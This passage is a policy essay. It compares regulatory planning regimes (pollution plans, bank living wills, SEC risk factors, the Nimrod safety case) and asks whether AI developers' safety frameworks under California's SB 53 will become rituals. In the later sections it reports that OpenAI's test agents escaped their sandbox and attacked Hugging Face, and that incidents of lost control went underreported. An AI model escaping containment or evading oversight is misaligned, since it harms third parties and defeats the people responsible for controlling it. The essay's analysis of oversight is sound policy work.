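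Measurement is also difficult because plants estimate and report their own releases. A plant that uses less than a certain amount of a chemical can stop reporting it, so its remaining releases look like zero. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

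*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years, supports the view that planning has some effect. It estimated that state pollution-prevention programs cut annual releases by 11 to 15 percent. The two results may be compatible, since an effect that starts large and fades would have a smaller average over a long period, but the studies did not cover the same programs.

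### Defective plans with good results

Since the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture has required each meat and poultry plant to identify where contamination could enter its process, set a limit at each of those points and record whether it stays within the limit. Unlike Massachusetts, the department also requires each plant to follow its plan, and it keeps inspectors on site.

In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 cases the plant had not finished analyzing its hazards. The resident inspectors could see whether workers followed the plan but generally lacked the training to judge whether the plan was adequate. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices thought it could take them up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

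Meanwhile, the share of meat samples with salmonella fell by 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Along with the planning rule, the department had introduced limits on salmonella and *E. coli* and tested for both, so the decline cannot be credited to the plans alone. Still, a reviewer would have judged the program a failure from the documents alone but a success from the salmonella figures alone.

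The research that Coglianese and Nash collected on environmental planning was similarly mixed. It suggested that mandatory planning can improve firms' behavior but does not guarantee improvement, and that voluntary programs without strong incentives do worse.

### Living wills for banks

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, it had no workable plan for going bankrupt without causing other firms to fail. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, usually called living wills. Each plan must explain how the bank could fail quickly and in an orderly way under the ordinary bankruptcy code. The Federal Reserve (the central bank) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, review each plan.

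American Banker's *Regulators rebuke living wills of three more banks* explains that a bank faces legal consequences only if both agencies find its plan "not credible". The bank must then fix the plan. If it does not, the agencies can require more capital or restrict its growth and activities, and after two more years they can order it to sell parts of the business.

Eleven of the largest banks filed plans in 2012 and again in 2013. The agencies published their first substantive assessment in August 2014. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014), they saw some improvement over the first round but told all eleven banks to correct shortcomings in their next plans. Mondaq's *Federal agencies release joint statement on second round resolution plans* describes two shortcomings the plans shared. The banks had made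 unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, investors, trading partners and regulators would behave in a crisis, and they had failed to make, or even identify, the changes in their own structure that would make an orderly failure more likely.

The first fault resembles Alyeska's assumption of five-knot winds. To illustrate the second, suppose a bank's London trading business runs on computers that belong to a subsidiary in New York. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, London may have to stop trading the next morning. The bank can write that it expects the computers to keep running, or it can move them to a separate company with enough cash to survive for six months. Either answer would fill the same page of a living will, but the bank's operations change only if it moves the computers.

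The agencies then disagreed about what to call these faults. The FDIC's board found that the plans "are not credible and do not facilitate an orderly resolution" (quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb discusses Shortcomings in Financial Company Resolution Plans*, 2014). The Federal Reserve did not make that finding, but said in its own statement that the banks had to "take meaningful action" and show the results in plans due in July 2015 (Federal Reserve, 2014). Without a joint finding, the agencies could not impose the law's penalties.

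In April 2016 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve jointly rejected the 2015 plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, and gave the banks until October to fix specific deficiencies. The FDIC alone also rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. By December, four of the five banks had satisfied both agencies. Wells Fargo had not, so they barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying any nonbank subsidiary. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after Wells Fargo had corrected its plan.

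In these years, banks closed or merged subsidiaries, set aside money for the ones that would have to keep operating, and moved shared services such as computer systems into companies that could survive a bankruptcy. Large dealers also changed their derivatives contracts so that trading partners could not all cancel at once when a parent company failed. New rules on capital and liquidity encouraged similar changes, so living wills were not the only cause. But the effect of living wills is unusually clear in the Wells Fargo case. The agencies named the faults before the deadline, and the bank fixed them after it missed the deadline and lost something it wanted.

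It is unclear whether the plans would work, since no American bank of this size has failed with one in force. When Credit Suisse ran into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for the bank but arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead. Regulators in a crisis may always prefer a rescue they can finish over a weekend. If so, living wills are useful mainly for the changes banks make while writing them.

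The latest reviews look gentler. On September 29, 2026, the agencies released letters on 15 plans that banks had submitted in October 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that the agencies doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiency in any of the 15. The absence of deficiencies could mean that a decade of corrections has left few serious faults, or that the agencies have become less willing to reject a plan. A finding of "significant uncertainty" without a deficiency does resemble the 2014 reviews, when the banks received criticism but no formal rejection.

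The FDIC also wants banks to write less. Its chairman, Travis Hill, proposed shifting from lengthy narratives by the banks to quick access to the operational data that officials need during a failure (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*). Later that month, the agency proposed reducing planning requirements for big banks (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

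There is a good case for collecting data from banks instead of narrative plans. On the night a bank fails, officials need to know who runs the payment system and which contracts they must keep alive, and a 300-page narrative of a hypothetical bankruptcy may not tell them. But a bank can hand over a list of its contracts without thinking about what would happen if half of them ended. The most useful findings of the 2014 and 2016 reviews were faults in the banks' reasoning, and a regulator that collects only data would have to do that reasoning itself.

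### Risk factors in company filings

Anyone can read the risk section of an American company's annual report, but no one approves it in advance, whereas two expert reviewers can reject a living will. Since December 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required most listed companies to describe in their annual reports the main factors that make their shares risky. Many already did so voluntarily. A 1995 law protects companies from some lawsuits over failed forecasts if they include "meaningful cautionary statements", so their lawyers had good reason to add risks and little reason to remove any.

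The SEC anticipated boilerplate and told companies not to present risks that could apply to any company, but they did so anyway. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for almost all of the growth. Reports also became more repetitive, less specific and more similar to the previous year's.

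Several studies have found that investors do learn something from these sections. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that the kinds of risk they described matched the kinds they faced. Investors' assessments of a company's risk also moved with its disclosures. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) counted how often companies mentioned particular people, places, organizations, dates and amounts, and found that the market reacted more strongly to more specific sections.

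*Lazy Prices* (2020), by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, helps reconcile the two sets of findings. They compared each company's report with its previous one. Most reports changed little from year to year. When a company changed its report substantially, its shares tended to do badly over the following months, and changes to the risk section predicted this especially well. Yet prices barely moved when the report came out. Most investors had missed the bad news in the text, probably because they expected last year's wording and did not check.

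Boilerplate can hide information without destroying it. A patient reader with software to compare two versions could have profited from documents that everyone else found useless, though the same reader might get less from them today. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that markets reacted less to risk factor disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis than before it, which suggests that the disclosures became less informative as companies listed more risks to protect themselves.

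Making the section compulsory did help in one respect, because it seems to have improved the worst disclosures more than the best. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared the years before and after the 2005 rule. While disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of being sued wrote fuller and more readable warnings and updated them more often. Once disclosure was mandatory, companies at lower risk of being sued improved theirs and the gap narrowed.

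None of this shows that writing the section changes how a company handles its risks. Investors may sell shares after reading about a weak supply chain, so the document can affect decisions and is not purely a ritual. But the managers who wrote it may do nothing about the supply chain. Disclosure to investors can work as intended without making anyone outside the stock market safer.

In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten the risk factor sections of company filings. It now asks for "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and requires a summary of no more than two pages if the section runs past fifteen. The SEC had told companies for 15 years to leave out boilerplate, but the new rule lets them keep generic risks if they put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". Deloitte and the University of Southern California examined the first filings by S&P 500 companies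 under the rule and found that the sections had become slightly longer on average. The pandemic had given companies new risks to report, which made the sections harder to shorten that year, but a company that can satisfy the rule by adding a two-page summary has little reason to cut anything.

The SEC has had more success against specific false statements. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges over its warning to investors that someone might misuse its users' data. According to the SEC, Facebook discovered in 2015 that the firm Cambridge Analytica had misused it, but kept presenting the risk as hypothetical for more than two years. The warning was specific enough to be false, and the SEC would have had a much weaker case if Facebook had written only that "data security is a challenge for all companies". A cautious lawyer would prefer the vaguer wording for that reason.

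### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, which makes it more ambitious than a list of risks. Britain made safety cases central to offshore oil regulation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Operators there must describe each installation, how they will prevent blowouts and what workers should do in an emergency, and the regulator must approve the safety case. Norway requires similar plans but not approval, and relies on companies, unions and the regulator to work out problems together. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* considered it too early to judge how well such planning rules control the risks of offshore drilling.

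The British Ministry of Defence also required safety cases for its aircraft, including old ones like the Nimrod MR2, a patrol plane whose basic design dated from the 1960s. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why.

His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refueling and reached a very hot air pipe in a compartment at the base of the wing. Engineers had created the danger in stages over 20 years by adding first the pipe, then an extension to it, and finally permanent equipment for refueling in the air.

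The safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, began the work in 2001 and did the first two phases. A team at the ministry managed the contract and completed the case in 2005. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the hot pipe. But when it handed over its work in 2004, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified", often with only a suggestion that someone do further work. The fire hazard was among them. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. He found that the ministry's team and QinetiQ both approved the reports without reading them properly. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards on a basis he considered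 unrealistic.

He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed particular people and organizations, but also their shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. So they produced documents to confirm what they already believed. The ministry had given the task to a relatively junior official. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had too little part in it, although they knew far more than the contractors about where it leaked.

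Haddon-Cave's review argued more broadly that safety cases had become a substitute for thinking about safety. Firms outsourced them to consultants who wrote long, obscure documents, and auditors checked that the process had taken place but not whether the argument was right. Haddon-Cave proposed calling them "risk cases", because a team asked to prove that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is. He wanted them to be short and written by the people who would use them.

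Unlike Alyeska's plan for a giant oil spill, the Nimrod safety case could have worked. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. Engineers could have replaced parts or stopped using the pipe in flight, and the ministry took such measures after the accident.

The review is very good evidence of how a safety case can fail despite detailed requirements, expert contractors and an independent adviser. But it examined only one case, and only because an aircraft had crashed. Nobody spent two years examining the safety cases of aircraft that landed safely, and some of those may have led engineers to fix dangerous faults, so the review is poor evidence of how often safety cases fail.

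### What a reviewer could do

| Document | Who reviewed it | What they could do about a bad one | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts pollution plan | A planner authorized by the state | Refuse to certify it, but not make the firm carry it out | Most surveyed plants carried out some projects |
| Meat plant's hazard plan | Resident federal inspectors | Find the plant in violation | Inspectors missed faulty analyses; salmonella fell |
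| Living will | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC | Reject it and then restrict the bank, if both agreed | Little penalty in 2014; corrections and one sanction in 2016 |
| Risk factors | SEC staff, courts and investors | Comment, sue over false statements or sell shares | Longer, more generic text that still held information |
| Nimrod safety case | The ministry's team, advised by QinetiQ | Refuse to sign it off | Both approved it without reading it properly |

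Legal power made the clearest difference at the banks. The same two agencies reviewed plans from many of the same firms under the same law in 2014 and 2016. After the agencies jointly rejected some plans in 2016, those banks had about six months to correct named faults, and most did. The threat of restrictions was not the only change, since the banks had also received two more years of advice. But Wells Fargo had received advice too, and it corrected its remaining faults only after the agencies restricted it.

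The ministry had the right to reject the Nimrod safety case but did not use it. The meat inspectors were present every day and could cite a plant for breaking the rules, but many could not tell a good hazard analysis from a bad one. QinetiQ had plenty of engineers who could, but it sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, and it was paid by the customer whose work it was supposed to question. Coglianese and Lazer had warned that private auditors have a reason to go easy on their clients.

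Massachusetts's experience suggests that reviewers may not always need strong powers. Its planners could not order a firm to do anything, yet chemical releases fell in states with laws of this kind. The laws probably worked because using fewer chemicals often saves money. Once firms had completed the profitable projects, a certified plan gave the state no way to make them carry out the rest. A bank gains much less from preparing for its own bankruptcy, so living wills needed an outside threat from the start.

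Close review also takes more resources. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has fewer resources per plant, checks them only afterwards. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the FDA visited each processor about once a year. In roughly half of those visits, the production line the inspector had come to see was not running, so the inspector read the paperwork instead.

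## Does the record carry over to AI developers?

Agencies, defense planners and private firms stopped using their plans, or never started, under much the same conditions. Applied to AI developers, that record suggests a short argument:

1. A required plan becomes a ritual when nobody with power uses it, nobody can reject it, and its author chooses what it contains.
2. The new AI laws create all three conditions.
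3. AI safety frameworks will therefore become rituals.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it must doubt either the general rule or the claim that the AI laws fit it.

### Is the general rule true?

As worded, the rule is partly circular, because a ritual by definition changes no decisions and a plan that nobody with power uses can hardly change one. The rule is informative only if it is about whether anyone with power *has* to use the plan. GPRA supports that version. Managers' use of performance data did not increase while the law only required agencies to report, but it did once leaders had to meet about the data. This is only a tendency, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used its plans without being required to.

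Massachusetts is the best counterexample. Nobody could force factories there to carry out their pollution plans, yet releases fell for several years in states with such laws, probably because using fewer chemicals saved money. So required safety plans may not become rituals where safety measures save companies money.

Some AI safeguards serve the developer's own interests, such as protecting model weights, its most valuable property, from theft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found them more precise about such security than about preventing misuse of released models. A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 74 percent on security but only 40 percent on safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest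 one reason is that security teams could borrow established methods. Self-interest may be another. But delaying a profitable model to test for a remote catastrophe costs money and rarely earns any, so the record should carry over best to promises to delay.

### Do the AI laws fit the rule?

A defender of SB 53 could reply that the law requires someone with power to use the framework. A large developer must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and must then do what it described. If it writes that a safety committee will examine the results before every launch, it is legally required to hold that review. Federal agencies had no comparable requirement until 2010.

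This is a serious objection, but the company also decides how much weight to give the committee's view. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, states that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Its leaders could hear a warning, accept the risk and launch without violating the framework. California's law therefore creates a point at which companies use their frameworks, but doesn't require the frameworks to affect the decision. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by letting a company proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

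Officials in California may have little power to reject a bad framework. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a company fails to publish a "compliant document", so a framework that skipped one of the ten required topics would probably be unlawful. But ARI, an advocacy group that opposes using SB 53 as a model for federal law, points out that a company could cover every topic by saying that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already on the market. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is good. Only the European regulator sees the full document and has strong powers to act on what it finds.

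Developers also choose most of the content, although those that signed the European code have to define measurable risk tiers. They may prefer to use one document everywhere, but they can send a detailed version to Brussels and publish a more general one in California. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, most of which predate SB 53, had a median score of 18 percent, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34 percent. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54 percent. The criteria were strict because they came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but the gap between 18 and 54 percent suggests that companies were promising less than they could have.

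Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". This is slightly unfair because the law also makes those intentions binding. The argument still fits California and New York fairly well, Illinois less well because of its audits, and the European Union poorly.

### How AI developers differ from earlier planners

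Competition mostly makes rituals more likely. An AI developer that delays a model might lose customers to a less careful rival, a risk that a federal agency doesn't face when it takes its plan seriously. Several companies have therefore made their promises depend on what their rivals do. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's newer framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models, while Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. When companies set their standards by each other's, they can all become less careful. Competition can occasionally have the opposite effect. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that a tougher law might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors.

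Making a company's own promises legally binding could help or hurt. A developer that breaks its framework risks a fine, which an agency that ignored its strategic plan did not. This risk makes sincere promises more credible, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to take promises out of the framework.

Rituals are less likely when few companies have to write frameworks. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, so a few specialists can read every framework closely, which nobody could do with the risk factors of thousands of listed companies. In February 2026, about a week after the release of a new coding model, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Outside readers can embarrass a company, but they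 cannot reject its framework, and they see only what it publishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists scarce public information and the lack of standard audits among the reasons outsiders have done few compliance checks.

Frequent releases probably do more than any other difference to keep AI frameworks from becoming rituals. No large American bank has had to use its living will, but an AI developer has to apply its framework each time it releases a major model. It runs tests, compares the results with its thresholds and publishes a summary, which gives people inside and outside the company repeated chances to notice a broken promise. But a launch shows only whether the company followed its own procedure, not whether the safeguards would stop a catastrophe, and a long run of uneventful launches could make everyone less careful.

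Many employees of AI developers may also believe in their company's safety plan, whereas a fifth of federal managers knew nothing about GPRA ten years after it passed. Some of them are more worried than their employers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI quotes current and former employees who see "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". People with such fears have a strong reason to insist that the company keep its promises, or to report it if it doesn't.

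The law protects only some employees well. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers only staff who handle the risk of critical incidents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA, 2025). An engineer on another team who learned that the company had skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees' beliefs can also mislead them, as happened with the people who signed off the Nimrod aircraft because they were sure it was safe.

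Secrecy makes compliance rituals more likely. GAO could survey federal managers and read the Pentagon's classified supplement, but no one has a comparable right to inspect an AI company in California. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, after publicly disclosing 27. The investigators learned this only after a serious attack prompted them to ask. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of a biological-weapons test could help someone build such a weapon, but an overseer could read that account in confidence.

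Fast technical change could make it harder for companies to treat their frameworks as a ritual, or easier for them to weaken them. A framework written in January may be out of date by summer, and a company that has to keep rewriting its framework can't simply change the date on last year's copy. OpenAI, for example, is rewriting its safety rules after its agents escaped from their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But each revision is also a chance to weaken the framework. Between February and August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise that outsiders would test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research with an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, but the next version referred only to "historical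 rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, though they accept that some may have reflected learning. SB 53 now requires published justifications, which should make unexplained weakening harder.

Expert readers, frequent releases and committed staff all help by making a broken promise more likely to be discovered. This works only if the promise is specific enough for people to tell whether the developer has broken it.

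### The price of a precise promise

Whether SB 53's fines give a company a reason to write vaguely depends partly on their size. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, and publishes a precise framework. Assume a 30 percent chance that it breaks one of its promises during the year, and a 20 percent chance that the Attorney General discovers the breach and proves it in court. With the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is:

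0.30 × 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $60,000

That is 0.012 percent of the company's annual revenue, or about one hour's worth. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would take in the same amount in a minute and a half.

Now suppose the developer's lawyers make the framework vague. The chance of a breach falls to 5 percent, because the developer has promised less, and the chance of proving one falls to 10 percent. The expected fine falls to $5,000, so the vague wording saves $55,000 a year. That would pay for about 37 hours of a lawyer's time at $1,500 an hour.

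| Scenario | Expected fine per year | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise framework | $60,000 | 0.012% | 0.0003% |
| Vague framework | $5,000 | 0.001% | 0.000025% |
| Precise, with a $10 million maximum | $600,000 | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| Precise, if a breach counts as 100 violations | $6 million | 1.2% | 0.03% |

The $10 million maximum was in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The last row matters because SB 53 sets the fine "per violation" without saying how to count violations. If a court treated each day of a breach as a separate violation, the total could grow quickly. Even then, each fine could be below the maximum, because the statute makes the amount depend on the severity of the violation.

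Fines this small are also unlikely to make a company keep an inconvenient promise. Suppose the smaller company expects a new model to bring in a tenth of its revenue, or nearly $1 million a week, and its framework requires three more weeks of outside testing. Waiting would postpone almost $3 million in sales, some of which the company might lose for good. If it launched early, with the same 20 percent chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $200,000. If the fine were its only reason to wait, the company would probably launch.

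AI developers face legal risks larger than the maximum SB 53 fine of $1 million. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws carry a penalty of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one such fine. But the state also wants OpenAI to repay money, surrender profits from the alleged violations and obey court orders about how it operates, any of which could cost far more.

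The lawsuit also shows that vague language offers limited protection. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about monitoring and secure testing, and that it violated its own internal policies. The state still has to prove these allegations. But a cautious lawyer might think general assurances of careful monitoring are safe, and here they became part of the case after something went wrong.

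Private plaintiffs cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but investors or customers might use a broken promise as evidence in a claim under another law. Facebook's $100 million settlement over its risk warnings gives some idea of what such a claim could cost, although that settlement was with a regulator. A 2 percent yearly chance of paying that much has an expected cost of $2 million a year, about 33 times the expected fine for the precise framework. A company that fears such lawsuits therefore has a much stronger reason to write vaguely than one that fears only SB 53.

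The effect of reputation is harder to estimate. A developer known for breaking its promises might lose corporate customers, safety researchers and the goodwill of legislators. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But a developer can also protect its reputation by making vague promises, because the public notices a broken promise more easily than an empty one. Concern for reputation encourages precise promises only if customers, reporters and employees think less of a company for making vague ones. Reputation probably influences a developer more than lawsuits do until there is an accident, after which lawsuits probably matter more. SB 53's fine has less influence than either, both before and after an accident.

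Ambiguity in a framework helps a company even if nobody intended it. In the February dispute, the Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the disputed model could not do. SB 53 allows mistaken statements about compliance if they are reasonable and made in good faith, and an ambiguous clause has more than one reasonable reading. A company can also keep its stricter promises outside the framework, where breaking them does not in itself violate SB 53. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and separate from the framework it wrote to comply with the law.

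### The case for publishing weak plans

A supporter of SB 53 could accept all of this and still defend the law, because weak frameworks may help legislators write better rules later. The companies have most of the expertise, so legislators can learn from the safeguards that companies choose and disclose. Supporters call this approach "trust but verify", after the principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* calls it a "critical first step" that should not be the last.

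On this view even a poor framework is useful. If seven companies publish frameworks and only two name a person who can stop a launch, a legislator learns that naming such a person is feasible and that five companies chose not to. The comparison by Stelling and colleagues is useful in a similar way, because it collects the best commitment on each point into something close to a first draft of a minimum standard. A framework might therefore influence legislation even if it changes no decision inside the company, and in that case it would not be entirely a ritual.

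The Hugging Face attack supports this defense less than it first seems to. It exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and by August OpenAI itself was asking for a stronger law. But that evidence didn't come from documents the law requires. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators had narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. That change may have excluded some of the most useful evidence.

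Legislators had the idea of requiring audits before they could have learned much from compliance with SB 53, since ARI mentioned bills with audit requirements in Illinois and Michigan soon after California passed that law. So Illinois's audit requirement may not be another success, even though it became law about nine months after SB 53.

California also has few procedures for turning evidence into rules. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. The state's annual incident summary will not cover frameworks, and SB 53 gives no official the job of comparing frameworks and proposing what they should contain.

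A deeper problem is that frameworks show what companies are willing to write, which may differ from what they do. The California report warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient" (in a passage that ARI quotes) and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting what the public knew. The Carnegie report credits the approach with empowering government to verify companies' claims. That describes the aim better than the law itself, since SB 53 includes no routine inspection.

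The defense that weak plans are worth publishing therefore depends on legislators using the evidence to set minimum standards within a few years. Congress took 17 years to add regular review meetings to GPRA, and a similar delay would leave SB 53 in its current form for many generations of AI models. In the meantime, a weak law might make a stronger one seem unnecessary. Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill partly because he thought its focus on the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security". Weak frameworks could do the same, and without minimum standards, reassuring the public could be the law's main effect.

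### Predictions for the first year

The argument leads to five predictions about compliance in 2026. Some of them would be much stronger evidence of ritual than others.

1. *Companies cover every topic but avoid firm limits.* Nearly every large developer publishes a framework that addresses all ten items, but few name a measurable test result that would stop a release. Numerical stopping conditions in most frameworks would contradict this. Vague frameworks would be only weak evidence of ritual, because a company that honestly doesn't know where to set a limit might also write vaguely.

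2. *Promises are most specific where keeping them benefits the company.* Frameworks describe the protection of model weights in detail but say little about how the company would keep control of a model that resisted oversight. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 6 percent for its measures against loss of control. Concrete measures, with dates and people responsible for them, would contradict the prediction.

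3. *Revisions weaken promises to delay.* More changes loosen these promises than tighten them, and some come within weeks of a release that the old wording would have affected. A company that tightened a threshold before testing a model to which it applied would be good evidence against this. The published justifications should help distinguish learning from convenience, unless they turn into boilerplate too.

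4. *California collects no fine for a broken framework.* Accusations come mainly from watchdog groups, employees and journalists, and the state relies on its older laws when it acts. A penalty under SB 53 would contradict the prediction and give other developers a better idea of how precise their promises have to be. The lack of one would be weaker evidence, since investigations often take longer than a year.

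5. *No framework changes a release.* This is the most important test. A company would contradict the prediction if it delayed, restricted or canceled a model because of a threshold that it had set before it saw the results. One well-documented case would show that not every framework is a ritual, though the others still could be. A company that delayed a model for reasons its framework never mentioned would show that it can be cautious, but not that the framework had anything to do with it.

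## What developers have published and done under the laws

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI updated its framework on December 30, two days before the law took effect. Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework in April 2026, OpenAI issued a new document in May, and Meta had revised its framework by June. All five companies have frameworks, but two have split their promises between a document for the law and one of their own.

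### Two documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's legally required framework is called the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic, it covers the risks of cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and AI systems sabotaging work or escaping control. It sets out tiers of capability for these risks and explains how the company limits them, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains a voluntary statement of best practice, even where best practice "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

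OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's California framework and as the public summary of its European one. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the parts that matter to regulators. The two can differ in how they define catastrophic risk, for example, and the Preparedness Framework does not depend on how much computing power went into a model.

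A skeptic would call this decoupling. SB 53 requires a company to follow its legal framework and to publish a justification when it materially changes that framework. If the Preparedness Framework is a separate, voluntary document, neither duty applies to it, and OpenAI could rewrite or ignore it. The legal framework also leaves out who decides on a release, and OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for that information. A lawyer for the state might argue that the reference makes the appendix binding too, but no court has considered the question.

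The companies have a reasonable defense. Neither company hid the arrangement, and anyone can read both documents, whereas decoupling usually means that outsiders see something different from what staff use. A voluntary policy can also include goals that a company isn't sure it can reach, which its lawyers would probably remove if the whole policy were enforceable. The law still partly covers voluntary policies, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

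The legal documents look to me more like an honest legal minimum than a deception. But the events of 2026 suggest that the voluntary documents, which the law constrains less, matter more inside the companies. The most serious accusation against OpenAI concerned a clause in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's most detailed public accounts of risk come from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment to pause on its own if necessary. It published its reasons, so it did not abandon the commitment quietly. But the commitment was in a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary, and SB 53's requirement to justify changes may not cover that policy.

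### How the five frameworks compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, describes the main features of all five frameworks. The table's information on Anthropic and Meta comes from the index, as does the point that OpenAI's leaders can override their advisers. The rest of the table comes from the companies' own documents.

| Developer | Thresholds | Who decides | When a model must wait |
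|---|---|---|---|
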